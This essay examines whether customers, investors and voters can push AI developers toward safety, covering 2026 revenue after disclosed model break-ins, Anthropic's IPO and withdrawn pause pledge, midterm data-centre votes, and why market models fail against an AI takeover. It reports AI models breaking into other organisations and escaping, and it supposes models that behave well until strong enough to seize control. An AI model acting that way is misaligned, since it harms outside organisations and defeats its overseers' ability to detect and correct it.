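### Customers after the summer break-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins in July 2026, and both companies' revenue still rose that quarter. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI's revenue from July to September was almost 50 per cent higher than in the previous quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47 per cent, to about $17 billion. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so their totals aren't strictly comparable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's paying customers increased slightly, to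 about 100 million.

OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) says the company's annual sales rate hadn't changed in two months and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its projections. Distrust could be one reason, but OpenAI had also cut its prices and shelved its newest model. An earlier report had put the annual rate near $70 billion, but Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the gap between the two figures partly to different accounting, so the gap doesn't mean that customers left in large numbers.

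The models can explain why most customers stayed. The break-ins harmed other organisations, and OpenAI's products remained as useful to its customers. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's growth to new models, lower prices and better agents. Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety and reports higher revenue, but PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the higher revenue is partly due to its popular coding tool.

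### Investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that the company had given investors 93 pages of risk warnings, including one that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*.

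The buyers may have thought the risk was small, or that Anthropic would handle it well. But even an investor who worries about an AI takeover has little reason to sell, because selling would not protect them if AI killed everyone. The share price therefore mostly reflects what the company would be worth if no such disaster happened. Investors have more reason to care about smaller incidents, which can lead to lawsuits, bans and lost sales.

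Investors may punish caution. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company. Anthropic's staff hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, so a decision that lowered the price by a tenth would cost them about $23 billion.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests with a social mission, and a separate trust can appoint four of its seven directors. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay the release of Mythos. He adds that they felt they were ahead of their rivals at the time.

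On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

### The withdrawn pledge and the call to slow down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, used to commit it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under a new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception covers a close race, when a pause would hurt the company most.

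Customers didn't visibly punish Anthropic for withdrawing the pledge, and its revenue grew by more than 140 per cent in the following quarter. Many customers had probably never heard of the pledge. In the month it was withdrawn, Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, which may have earned it more trust than it lost over the new policy. A company can evidently keep a reputation for safety after withdrawing one of the commitments that reputation was based on.

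In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted without waiting for anyone else, and also proposed that companies and countries coordinate the pace of development. Anthropic did not commit to slowing down alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace its work, and in November he called the race between developers "a bad thing".

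If customers and investors rewarded caution, Anthropic could gain by slowing down alone. Amodei's appeal to his rivals suggests he doesn't expect this.

It is also unclear how slowly Amodei wants to go. In an interview on the day of the listing, he compared AI development to a car that used to travel at 60 miles an hour and could now reach 200. He said Anthropic might choose 90, which would still be 50% faster than before. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate, and that most of the acceleration came from AI tools helping its researchers. Amodei hasn't necessarily broken his promise to take as long as necessary, because it didn't specify a pace.

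### What voters objected to

In the midterm elections on 3 November, 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Voters in ten states chose new limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

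The industry lost these votes, but the results are little evidence of whether voters fear a takeover. The National Law Review lists voters' main concerns as electricity demand, the size of the buildings, local incentives, how quickly projects are approved and whether residents have a say in the approvals. In Ohio, which had about half the measures, a local researcher told FOX 2 Detroit (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026) that people across the state worried about electricity bills and the power grid. The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so voters could give the same answer whether they feared a rogue model or a higher electricity bill.

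CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence of worry about AI itself. Most voters in its exit poll thought AI does more harm than good, and those voters opposed data centres near them. But the harm they had in mind could have been lost jobs or false information rather than an AI takeover. In a Wisconsin poll cited in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among their concerns.

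The new limits also wouldn't prevent dangerous training. Many cap a data centre at 25 megawatts. A site of that size could run about 25,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under four months at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Developers can also build in another town or use their existing data centres.

The elections may matter more because of who won. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, won a House seat. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members of both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. Voters angry about their electricity bills may have elected people who will regulate AI for other reasons.

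### Why a takeover doesn't fit the models

A takeover would harm even people who had never used AI, whereas in both models people who refuse to use it come to no harm. Suppose a developer with 100 million customers creates a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, and the risk shrinks in proportion as customers leave. One customer leaving would reduce the risk by one in ten billion. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so the extra safety is worth a tenth of a cent to the customer who leaves. Almost anyone who finds the product useful would keep it, even if everyone would be better off with all the customers leaving together.

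Customers have even less influence over models that a company uses only internally. These models have no outside users, so the expected penalty in Alalawi and colleagues' formula is zero, however strict the regulator is. The developer then has no reason to pay for safety in the models most likely to start a sudden takeover.

The models also assume that people learn from experience. Users leave an unsafe developer, and other developers see its losses and avoid its mistakes. In Bashir and colleagues' example, a developer that cheats loses nine rounds of sales if the customer checks. After a successful takeover, there would be no later rounds in which customers could leave or developers could improve.

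### Smaller failures as warnings

Defenders of public pressure can reply that a takeover is unlikely to be the first serious failure. Less capable models would escape first and do limited damage, and people would demand rules before a stronger model tried to. The summer break-ins partly support this, since they led to federal investigations and made new safety rules more likely. Unlike customers, voters can also elect lawmakers to regulate models that aren't for sale and protect people who never use AI.

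But a warning helps only if people see it and care. Some models may give no warning because they behave well until they are strong enough to take over. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, voters may care more about the electricity bills they pay every month, since the attack didn't affect most of them. Americans also won't elect another Congress until November 2028, and a model could become dangerous well before then.

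Voters may do better against a slow takeover, because some of its effects would reach them early. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. Those people could object to a ministry handing its decisions to AI while the ministry still had staff who could do the work. As customers, though, the same people might choose a bank whose loans are cheaper because it has replaced its loan officers with AI.
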